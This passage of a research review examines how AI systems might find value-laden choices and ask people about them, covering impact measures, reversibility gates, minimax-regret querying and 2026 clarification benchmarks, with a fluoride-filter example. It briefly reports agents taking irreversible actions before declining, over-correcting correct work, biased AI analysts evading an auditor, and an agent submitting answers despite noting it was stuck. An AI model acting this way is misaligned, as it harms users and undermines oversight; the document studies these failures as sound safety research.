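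The results are encouraging about damage that gets in the way of many goals, since one meaningless goal protected patterns that nobody had told the agent to protect. They are less informative about detection. None of these agents asked questions, so the experiments don't measure the rate of needless ones. The green patterns also counted as side effects only because the game's designers chose to count them. Turner and colleagues note that their agent could push crates around with little penalty, because it could put them back later. If a player had cared about a crate's original position, the penalty would hardly have reflected that.

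### Objective and value impact

Turner uses the term "objective impact" for what the random goals detect, which is an event's importance to agents in general. Value impact is its importance to agents with particular goals. He imagines a planet of robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian, the robots would lose everything they valued, but humans wouldn't mind. An asteroid striking the Earth, however, would matter to anyone who lived there, including a pebble-collecting robot, which couldn't continue collecting if it were destroyed. Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion, for example, brings a position that someone may happen to want and money that is useful for almost any goal.

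Objective impact still depends on where an agent is. A robot on its own distant planet has no reason to care about the asteroid. The asteroid's importance is objective only in that it doesn't depend on nearby agents' goals.

In the filter example, disposing of the spent medium is the clearest case of objective impact, because a contaminated well makes almost any goal harder to achieve. Disposal scores high on both measures, regardless of how certain the AI is about how much will seep out.

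The choice between the two fluoride levels has both kinds of impact. Waiting two more hours for 20 litres leaves less time for almost any other activity, so a measure that includes household time would register the delay. Marked teeth are mostly a value impact, since they rarely stop anyone from doing anything. If the delay crosses the threshold, the AI would ask about the choice, but might describe it to the village as a matter of convenience.

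Declaring the filter free of leaching is harder to score. The declaration has no physical effect until somebody believes it and drinks the water, and the AI needs a model of human behaviour to predict that. A builder could avoid this need by having the AI always assume that somebody drinks the filtered water. The score then depends on whether the AI considers only the most likely outcome, in which nothing leaches, or also the 20% chance that something does. If it considers both, and severe poisoning would score 0.5, the average score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which may or may not cross the threshold.

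Bone char is almost pure value impact, because a household that has one medium can replace it with the other. In their work on *SafeLife*, Turner and colleagues prove a result that shows how little the choice can score. Take any goal that rates each state between 0 and 1. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

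(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

A goal can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ). If swapping the medium takes two steps and γ is 0.996, as in the earlier gridworlds, the difference is at most about 2 out of a possible 250, or less than 1%. This holds even for a goal that rewards having alumina in the filter at every step, because an agent with that goal would swap the medium.

A household could also swap the housings, and the two error tolerances lead to the same filter. So the measure produces no question about the housings, the tolerances or bone char, and it is wrong only about bone char. It might catch the other three value-laden choices, which is better than the 90% confidence rule did. But it would catch two of them only if the builder had included household time and assumed that people drink the water.

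Both formulas count the agent's own options. An AI that designs filters and never visits the village could still design them as effectively after the well was ruined. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from it. A builder could instead calculate what a household would still be able to do. The AI would then need to know at least that people need water and get tired carrying it, but it wouldn't need to predict what they want.

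### Agents that ask before doing something permanent

Developers have recently begun to make AI agents that use computers ask before taking irreversible actions. They mostly use much simpler tests than relative reachability. In the system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, the developer labels each type of action as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). The system asks the user to approve any action labelled "always" and takes any labelled "never" without asking. A language model judges whether the remaining actions need approval.

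A gate on destructive actions can prevent much damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies what agents do when a user tells them that their correct work is wrong. Many undo it. The researchers added a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut this over-correction by about 72%. The gate did less to stop agents from confessing to mistakes they hadn't made, but it stopped many of them from acting on the confession.

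Language models also respond to permanence without a gate. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in whether an action could be undone, such as moving a thumbnail to the trash or deleting it permanently. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. A later check found that 13 of the 24 pairs testing reversibility or stakes also differed in some other way, so the exact figures are unreliable. The models were also trained on a great deal of text about what people regret deleting, and the experiment can't separate that knowledge from a grasp of permanence.

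An agent has to make this check before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent should find out whether a seat is available before it cancels anything. Some agents take the irreversible step first and then say they are declining the task.

Recognising permanence can be difficult. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a general-purpose model that looked at images of simulated robot tasks could barely tell which situations were irreversible. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal image features did much better, but its success didn't carry over to other kinds of task. These errors are purely technical. An AI that didn't know groundwater flows downhill could miss the seepage however well its builder had designed the impact measure.

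Most of these systems also rely on somebody's judgement of what counts as undoing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the cost of compensation is "prohibitive", which depends on who bears it. *POLAR* (2026) multiplies weights assigned by annotators. For example, an action might be impossible to reverse exactly but possible to compensate for. If the compensation has a weight of 0.9 and the loss it involves has a weight of 0.2 (both figures are invented), the action scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 for reversibility. An annotator has to decide how much weight to give the loss. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that works from written records without an AI model, but acknowledges that creating and reviewing the records still takes judgement.

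### Where values come in

Relative reachability is less value-agnostic than it looks. Its formula treats all states alike, but somebody has to decide what counts as a state. Suppose the AI's description of a household records which medium is in the filter and whether the family has ever drunk water that passed through bone. That gives four states. Once the family has used a bone char filter, the two states in which it has never drunk such water can never be reached again, so the score is 2/4. This is as high as the score for the ruined well, so the detector would ask about bone char after all.

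However, the AI could also record whether the family has ever drunk from the left-hand housing, and the choice of housing would then score 0.5 too. Once anything has happened, it is permanently true that it happened, and nothing in chemistry or physics distinguishes the history of the bone from that of the housing. A builder who records only the bone's history is using her knowledge of what people mind.

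Describing everything in great detail causes the same problem. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan raised the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat alters all the weather a year later. In a detailed enough description, every action changes nearly everything, so a detector that compared such descriptions would trigger a question about every step. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to use coarser descriptions, but see two problems with it. Small actions can still change the weather enough to show up in a coarse description, and a more advanced AI may benefit from changing its own description, so that the designer no longer controls the level of detail.

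Lindner and colleagues find more promise in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than two exact histories. A wingbeat changes which day it rains without changing the chance of rain by much, whereas burying the medium makes contamination much more likely. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had built a measure on this idea. The idea seems right for chaotic effects, but it doesn't help with bone char, because the probability that the water has passed through bone goes from 0 to 1, and so does the probability that it has passed through the left-hand housing.

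Even when the description includes the right things, its level of detail affects the score. In the disposal example, burying the medium made three of the six states unreachable. If the AI recorded contamination in ten grades plus "clean", there would be 33 states. A burial that caused only the lowest grade of contamination would make just the three states with a clean well unreachable, and the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.09 even though the well was in the same condition. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, because people often value being able to reach some much more than others. With the original six states, a weight of 3 for those with a clean well and 1 for the rest would raise the score to 9/12, or 0.75. They propose learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the measure more useful, but it would then include a human model.

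The choice of units raises a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI will choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A detector that measured mass would flag the oxygen but not the toxic waste. The builder could have it measure toxicity instead, but she would do so because she knows that people don't want to be poisoned.

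Attainable utility preservation avoids choosing weights by drawing its goals at random. Random goals may be enough for objective impact, since almost any goal becomes harder to achieve when equipment breaks. Turner and colleagues also speculate that when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, a few "somewhat task-relevant" goals would make it act cautiously. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then penalising it for changes that affect any of these tasks. Such an agent would take care around vases because a person had chosen handling them as one of its goals. Adding more goals doesn't necessarily help. In *SafeLife*, agents with four or eight random goals did worse than those with one, which surprised the experimenters.

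The remaining setting is the threshold. Turner and colleagues interpret λ as, loosely, the designer's belief about how badly she may have specified the task. If she sets it too high, the agent does nothing. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the game and so made every auxiliary goal unattainable, and no agent with a λ above 1 reached it. Designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. A builder could tune a detector with less danger, because a threshold that is too cautious only produces extra questions, but she would still need the villagers to tell her which questions were unnecessary.

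*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automates the tuning of a method descended from attainable utility preservation. The system becomes more cautious after each bad outcome and less cautious after good ones. Someone still has to define a bad outcome and decide how many to accept. Suppose the village counted every refused filter as a bad outcome, and a detector became more cautious by lowering its threshold. After enough refusals, the threshold would be low enough for the AI to ask about bone char. By then the AI would also be asking about filter housings, because a household can swap a filter's housing as easily as its medium.

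## Can a system find what its instructions leave open and ask only about that?

Uncertainty and impact measures rely on technical signs that people might care about a choice. A value-laden decision point is also one that the task leaves open, so an AI could instead identify the choices its instructions don't settle and ask only about those. This looks more promising for a science-only AI, because whether an instruction settles a choice depends on the instruction and the engineering.

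The instruction for the fluoride filter sets one condition, fluoride below 1.5 mg/L. Every option in the six choices is compatible with that condition, so the instruction, read literally, leaves all six choices open. Engineers usually narrow the options with measures, which are quantities they try to improve once a design meets the condition. Suppose the builder tells the AI to prefer low fluoride, fast flow, low cost, little seepage into the nearest well, early delivery and a low chance that anything harmful leaches out. The AI can then settle some choices itself and ask about the rest.

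### Ties and trade-offs

An AI that trusts its measures can discard dominated options. An option is dominated if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The options that remain form the Pareto front. Suppose four versions of the filter leave 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 mg/L of fluoride and deliver 5, 7, 6 and 10 litres an hour. The AI drops the version that leaves 1.3 mg/L, because the one that leaves 1.2 is both purer and faster. The other three stay on the front, because switching from any one of them to another means accepting either more fluoride or a slower flow.

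Options can also tie, scoring the same on every measure. The AI then has to check whether they differ in any other feature it records, such as a material's colour or origin. If their records are identical, it has nothing to ask about.

**Constructed example: how this test treats the six choices.**

| Choice | How the options compare | Does the AI ask? | Value-laden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | Both lead to the same filter | No | No |
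| Housing | Too close for the AI to separate | Only if it records a feature in which the housings differ | No |
| Medium | Tie | Only if it records a feature in which the media differ | Yes |
| Fluoride level | Less fluoride against faster flow | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration about leaching | Earlier delivery against a lower chance of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Disposal | Lower cost against less seepage | Yes | Yes |

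The AI asks about three of the four value-laden choices regardless of what else it records, which is a better result than the 90% confidence rule gave. But the builder put seepage and leaching on her list because she knew people drink from wells. Without seepage on the list, burying the waste would dominate carting it away because burial is cheaper, and the AI would bury it without asking.

A builder could list more measures, but each one makes it harder for any design to dominate another. If 1,000 designs had scores on each measure that were independent of their scores on the others, the Pareto front would contain on average about 7 designs with two measures, 29 with three and 76 with four. Real measures are usually related, so these figures are only a rough guide.

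Options that score equally on a measure can also differ in who gains and who loses. In machine learning, this happens when several models predict equally well overall but disagree about individual cases, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models predict which of 100 household filters will wear out within a year, and each is right for 90 of them. If they make their mistakes on different filters, they disagree about 20 households. Neither model is more accurate, but the choice between them determines which ten households get a wrong prediction, and some of those households may go on drinking from a filter that no longer works. An AI could find this disagreement by comparing the two sets of predictions, without knowing anything about the households.

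### Many analysts with the same data

Some choices stay open because several methods are respectable and nobody has ranked them. Many-analysts studies, which compare the answers of independent teams given the same data and question, show how much this can matter. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of other players (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

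Even the count of teams depends on how one reads their reports. When three data scientists scored all 29 teams for *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 22 (76%) came out as a "yes".

In a later study of social policy, 73 teams disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. The organisers identified many of the teams' decisions, but according to Balaji and colleagues these explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results. This is discouraging for a detector, because even a careful list of the open choices did not show which ones had affected the results.

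Studies like these take human researchers a long time. One in finance used 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, according to Gao and Xiao (2026). Their paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated its design with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. The agents analysed ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the American stock market. When asked whether trading volume had risen, agents that counted dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true, since the price of a share can rise. That one choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers about volume. On another question, the typical answer changed from +1.6% to −0.6% a year depending on whether the agents ignored the plus or minus sign of a correlation.

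Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one on red cards. They fixed the exact quantity each analyst had to estimate, and a separate AI auditor rejected analyses with serious faults. The 3,303 analyses that passed still reached conflicting conclusions. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were told to search hard for support. The second group concluded that the hypothesis was supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. The auditor narrowed this gap but didn't close it, so an AI biased towards a particular result could often reach it through the choices left open, without doing anything an auditor would reject.

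### Turning disagreement into questions

An AI could look for open choices by running many copies of itself and asking about whatever they disagree on. This needs no information about people, but it only finds choices that the copies make differently. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line, and none tried a method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. They also ran 35 agents built on OpenAI models, and 34 of those measured volume in shares. Comparing these agents would have revealed almost no disagreement about how to measure volume, even though that choice reverses the answer.

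It seems better to have an AI list the options directly. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers. One agent read each paper's data and code and listed 138 to 266 options for each, covering 10 to 28 decisions. Another agent judged whether each option was defensible, and accepted 952 of the 1,857 without reservation. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The choices most able to overturn a conclusion were largely missing from the published text. The procedure cost between $28 and $96 per paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 324 papers.

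A list like this can be very long. Balaji and colleagues extracted the decisions from 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. They found 317 open questions with 777 possible answers in total, although repeating the last stage on identical input gave between 281 and 317 questions. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm readers and hide the effects that matter. An AI asked to describe its own open choices may also leave some out. In the same study, between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in an analyst's code but not in its written report, and that share roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the reports.

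To shorten the list, Balaji and colleagues kept questions that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which the analyses split substantially. They measured the split by the effective number of options, 1/Σp², where p is the share of analyses that chose each option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. They required a value above 1.5, and 17 of the 317 questions qualified.

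This wouldn't help much for the filter. If 200 science-only AIs each designed one, about half would presumably use bone char and half alumina, since they have no reason to prefer either. The effective number of options would be close to 2, both for this choice and for the housing.

Statisticians also shorten the list by dropping any choice that doesn't change the answer. An AI designing a fluoride filter could drop the error tolerance this way, but it would drop bone char too, because the fluoride level is the same with either medium. A test for ties would pick up bone char, but also every other tie. The AI can't assume that ties are harmless, either. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models reached different results from the same data partly because their programs sorted tied records differently, which changed which record counted as first.

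All these agents were also language models trained on human writing, including a great deal about which methods researchers find acceptable. A science-only AI could learn the mathematics of those methods, but it is less clear where it would learn that a reviewer would object to one of them.

### A robot that may not touch what it hasn't asked about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the strongest formal method for asking only about open choices. It describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or where a box stands. The robot knows it may change the "free" features and must not change the "locked" ones. The rest are "unknown" because the person who set the task didn't mention them. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until that person gives permission to change it.

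In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It may change its own position and the switch. Its instructions don't cover a clean carpet, three doors (d1, d2 and d3) or three boxes (b1, b2 and b3), which might hold something fragile. Door d1 is open and the other two are closed.

If the robot asked about all seven unknown features, the person would find it tedious. Zhang and colleagues' idea is that a feature is worth asking about only if the robot's best plan would change it under some set of answers. The robot finds these features by making a plan, locking what the plan changes, and planning again:

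1. With nothing locked, the best plan is to walk across the carpet, which gets it dirty. So the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best plan is to go through d1, push b1 aside and open d2. That adds b1 and d2.
3. With the carpet and b1 locked, the robot would push b2 aside instead and open d2. That adds b2.
4. With the carpet and both of those boxes locked, it would walk around all the boxes and open d2. That adds nothing new.
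5. With the carpet and d2 locked, no plan reaches the switch.

Four features are therefore relevant: the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant because no best plan changes them, and d1 is irrelevant because it is already open. Seven features can be locked in 128 combinations, but the robot only has to plan for these five combinations. Any combination that leaves the carpet unlocked, for example, has the same best plan as the first. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure always finds every relevant feature. In the worst case, though, the number of plans it has to make doubles with each relevant feature.

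This improves on asking about large or permanent effects. Box b3 might contain an irreplaceable vase, and an impact measure would give a high score to breaking it. But the robot has no reason to go near the vase, so it doesn't need to ask about it.

### Choosing a question by its worst case

The person may not want to answer even four questions. Zhang and colleagues suppose the robot already has a safe but perhaps slow plan, and may interrupt once to ask about at most k features. It chooses the features by minimax regret. A question's regret is how much worse off the robot ends up than if it had asked the best alternative. This depends on the answers, so the robot considers the worst case for each question and asks the one whose worst case is least bad.

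In symbols, let q be the set of features the robot asks about, and c the set that the person really regards as free. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best plan open to the robot after it hears the answers. The worst-case regret of asking q is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where the maximum runs over every alternative question q′ and every possible c. The robot asks the q with the smallest MR(q).

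As an invented example, suppose the robot reaches the switch in 20 seconds by crossing the carpet, 30 by moving b1, 32 by moving b2 and 45 by walking around the boxes. The last three routes all need d2. There is also a 60-second detour that changes nothing. The robot is allowed to ask about two features.

**Constructed example: the worst case for each pair of features.**

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Time lost |
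|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | Only b1 and d2 are free, so it walks around the boxes (45 s) when it could have moved b1 (30 s) | 15 s |
| Carpet and b1, or carpet and b2 | Only b1 and d2 are free, so it takes the detour (60 s) when it could have moved b1 (30 s) | 30 s |
| Any pair without the carpet | Only the carpet is free, so it takes the detour (60 s) when it could have crossed the carpet (20 s) | 40 s |

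The robot should ask about the carpet and d2. The calculation includes no estimate of how likely the person is to mind a dirty carpet, whereas calculating the value of information required an estimate of the chance that the village objects to bone char.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret, an older idea, to an agent that knows only a range of possible goals. Regan and Boutilier point out that methods based on expected value need prior probabilities for the goals, while minimax regret gives a guarantee that holds whichever goal in the range is correct. The drawback is that a very unlikely set of answers counts as much as a likely one. If people almost never let robots walk on carpets, the robot in the example will still use half its question to ask about the carpet.

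Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The robot incurred no penalty for crossing a carpet and usually incurred one for crossing bare floor, so permission to cross carpets could help it. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a greedy method that builds up a question from whichever plan would currently cause the most regret. The greedy method did well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets and did worse as the limit rose. In an example on Zhang and colleagues' slides, the greedy method picks a pair of carpets with a worst-case regret of 10, while another pair has a worst-case regret of 1.

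They also assumed, in some tests, a fixed chance that the person would say yes about any carpet. Their method still gave better results on average than the greedy one unless that chance was close to 0 or 1. The results show that the method picks efficient questions from a list of carpets. No person took part in any of these tests, so they don't show whether people would find those questions worth answering.

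### When the robot has no safe plan to start from

The original drawing had no detour, so the robot couldn't reach the switch without permission. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The paper's main example can be restated for the filter. Suppose the AI has two plans for testing a prototype. Both use the village's storage shed, but one also uses the school's tap and the other uses the clinic's. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it may use the shed and a 60% chance for each tap. If it asks about the shed first, a refusal rules out both plans, so half the time it stops after one question. Otherwise it asks about one tap, and asks about the other only if the answer is no. This takes 1.7 questions on average.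 Starting with a tap, where a yes is more likely, takes 2.24 if the AI responds to a no by asking about the other tap before the shed.

The robot finds such an order by keeping two lists. The first has an entry for each plan, listing the features the plan would change. The second has an entry for each smallest group of features that would block every plan if they were all locked, which here is either the shed alone or both taps together. There is no safe plan if every entry in the first list contains a locked feature, and there is one if every entry in the second contains a free feature. So the robot favours features that are likely to deal with many entries. With the probabilities above, the shed scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75 and each tap scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

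In tests on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule and a slightly more elaborate one came close to the fewest possible questions. With 14 carpets, computing the exact best order took about 41 seconds per question.

Unlike the 2018 method, this one needs a probability for each answer, and a science-only AI has no basis for one. It could assume even odds for everything, and in the example it would still start with the shed. But if the true chances were 90% for the shed and 10% for each tap, the best order would start with the taps and take 2.09 questions on average, whereas an AI that assumed even odds would take 2.71. This difference seems small. Poor probabilities make the AI ask extra questions, but they never make it use a tap without permission. This version could therefore omit the human model it calls for with little harm.

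### What a person has to supply first

For the features on its list, the method comes very close to what the builder of a science-only AI wants. The robot never changes an unknown feature without permission, so misjudging what people want can't make it miss a choice about one. It skips questions that couldn't affect its plans, and the 2018 version chooses among the rest without guessing the answers.

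However, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the robot receives its list of features from outside and that the person understands them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that this knowledge is often missing in practice. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it because its designer never included the effect on the rug. Zhang's robot has a model in which walking on a carpet makes it dirty, so it only needs to find out whether anyone minds, but the box-pushing robot can't ask about an effect its model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues think it practically impossible to identify every such effect at the design stage, partly because of cultural differences between developers and users.

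Analyses of the red-card data suggest that a list written in advance can leave out a lot. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into categories fixed beforehand, and about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit any of them. When Balaji and colleagues worked from the code instead, 60% of the most common decisions they found had no counterpart in that earlier list. Experts wrote that list about their own field, so a builder who lists what might matter to a village she has never visited will probably do worse.

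Somebody also has to supply the reward, the single score by which the robot ranks its plans. This matters most for the two fluoride levels. A Pareto front keeps both, as a trade-off between fluoride and waiting time. To use Zhang and colleagues' method, the builder has to combine the two into one number. One version of the filter then scores higher, so the AI has no reason to ask about the choice.

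Regan and Boutilier's approach could help here, because it lets the builder leave the reward uncertain and has the AI ask yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose w is the number of hours a household would be willing to wait to remove another 1 mg/L of fluoride from its 20 litres. The slower filter removes 0.4 mg/L more and takes two hours longer, so it is better if w is above 5. If the builder believes w is between 0 and 20, choosing the faster filter could leave a household worse off by the equivalent of up to 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6 hours, and choosing the slower one by up to 2, so the slower filter is the safer guess. If she believes w is between 0 and 8, those figures become 1.2 and 2 hours, and the faster filter is safer. Asking the household whether w is above 5 would settle the choice, but without an answer it depends on the builder's range for w, which is a belief about people.

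In one of two simplifying assumptions, Zhang and colleagues treat the answers as independent, so permission to move one box reveals nothing about the next. A family that refuses bone char will probably also refuse glue made from hooves, but an AI that did the same would ask about each separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask about one box if it knew the same answer applied to all of them. To know which materials would get the same answer, the AI would have to know why people object to them.

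The other assumption is that a feature is either free or locked, whatever is at stake. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a user might tolerate some dirt on the rug if avoiding it made the robot ten times slower. A village might accept a little seepage to save half the cost, but not to save 5%. Also, only one person answers the questions, so the buyer of a filter might allow fluoride to seep into a well that only her neighbour uses.

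### Bone char on the list

Suppose the AI's list of features includes whether the water touches material from animals, and nobody has told the AI whether that is acceptable. Bone char and alumina score the same on every measure but differ in that feature, so a test for ties works as intended and the AI asks the village.

Zhang and colleagues' method gives a different result. The AI treats animal origin as locked and can use alumina without affecting any other unknown feature. Since alumina is just as good, the AI would gain nothing from permission to use bone char, so it builds the alumina filter without asking, as it also did when it used the value of information. If bone char were slightly cheaper, the AI would benefit from permission and might ask for it.

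Now suppose animal origin is missing from the list. If the AI records nothing else that distinguishes the two media, it treats them as interchangeable and uses bone char if that is one cent cheaper, without any warning from either method.

The builder could try to be safe by listing everything she can think of, including which way the water turns inside the housing. The test for ties would then produce a question about the housing, and so would Zhang and colleagues' method if the AI expected the left-hand housing to flow slightly better. A long enough list would also include whether the water touches aluminium oxide. Every design would then change some unknown feature, so the AI couldn't build anything until the village had answered. Who should write the list and how long it should be are separate questions, but chemistry doesn't supply the entry about animals. A science-only AI that wrote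 its own list might well describe bone char as a porous form of calcium phosphate. It would then ask the upper village whether drinking water may pass through calcium phosphate, and the families who refuse bone char might well say yes.

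## How well do language models pick the questions that matter, and where did they learn it?

A language model trained on ordinary human writing probably wouldn't describe bone char to the village as calcium phosphate. It has learned from a great deal of text about what people will and won't eat and drink, so it can describe a choice in the words people use for it. This makes language models better placed than a science-only AI to pick out the choices people care about. In 2026, several research groups tested the questions that language models ask. The models often failed to ask any, and most of the tests were about missing facts rather than choices that involve values.

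### How a model comes up with a question

One method is to sample several guesses at what a task means and ask about the point where they differ. Suppose a language model writes ten guesses at what the villagers mean by a household filter. Half assume a family of five and half a family of ten. Nine assume that the water is free of bacteria, and one assumes that the filter has to remove them. The model can measure how much information an answer would give by the entropy of the split, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of guesses on each side. The entropy is 1 bit for family size and 0.47 bits for bacteria, so the model asks about family size first.

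That may be the wrong order, because bacteria could make a whole family ill, while an undersized filter would only make them wait. Sampling also tends to miss rare concerns. If one reading in 50 includes the possibility that somebody might refuse bone char, a sample of ten readings will miss it 82% of the time. A science-only AI couldn't use the method as it stands, because the readings are guesses at what people mean.

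*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a small language model, including one of this kind called IntentSim. IntentSim raised the model's accuracy in judging whether a request lacked information from 66% to 73%. But the model's score on a travel-planning test barely changed, from 26.7% to 27.6%. Detecting that a request is unclear seems to be of limited use if the model can't identify which question would help.

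CLEAT itself trains a model on whether its questions improve the result:

1. The training software pauses an agent partway through a task. The software has access to the simulated user's real goal, but the agent doesn't.
2. The software runs the rest of the task several times with a particular question added, and several times without it.
3. It scores each run by how well the result serves the user's goal, minus any charge for asking.
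4. The difference between the two average scores is the value of the question. A small controller learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the same runs which questions to ask and how to use the answers.
5. When the agent is in use, the controller has it ask the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, and only one arrives before the user's deadline. If the agent guesses, it is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average. If it asks about the deadline, it is always right and scores 1, so the question is worth 0.5. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her, but the average score would stay at 0.5, so that question is worth nothing.

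With this training, the small model had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried. Its biggest lead over the best alternative was 13.2 percentage points, in travel planning. A question can also become more valuable during training, as the agent learns to use the answer.

The method has the same weakness as the value-of-information formula. If the score for the fluoride filter ignores objections to bone char and asking carries even a small penalty, the agent would learn in training not to ask about those objections.

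### Tests that take something out of the instructions

Researchers usually test whether models detect a gap by removing part of a complete task. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 such variants from three existing sets of tasks, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model marked the pieces of information in each task, estimated how much an agent would need each one and how easily the agent could guess it, and deleted one or two. Agents then attempted the variants without help, and Pu and colleagues sorted the variants by whether the agents always failed, got varying results, or reliably guessed what was missing.

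Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original tool-use task at least once in three attempts. Its success rate fell to 47% on the variants, but rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the software tasks.

The number of questions also depended on what the model was told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Its gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, so some of the questions it didn't ask would have helped.

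A model could do well on tests like these by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises needless questions as well as missed ones. It has 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five added "blockers", such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent usually has to start work before it can discover a blocker. It can then question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information if the question is about a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

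The score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of blockers the agent asks about) with precision (the share of its questions that concern a blocker):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores about 15%.

**Results from Trinh and colleagues for the best and worst performers on each kind of task, by tasks completed when asking.**

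| Task and model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

An agent has to resolve every blocker to complete a task, so completion rates are a harsh measure, and newer models may well do better. Still, even the best recall left nearly four in ten blockers undiscovered. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes failed to act on gaps it had noticed. In 45% of its failures related to following the user's intent, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Every task contained blockers, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model can recognise a task that needs no questions.

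The kind of information that is missing makes a large difference. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do and which files it may open) either vague or unstated. The models worked in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the results show only how often they asked and what they did otherwise.

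**What agents did when one kind of information was unstated, from Huang, Li and colleagues.**

| Unstated | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

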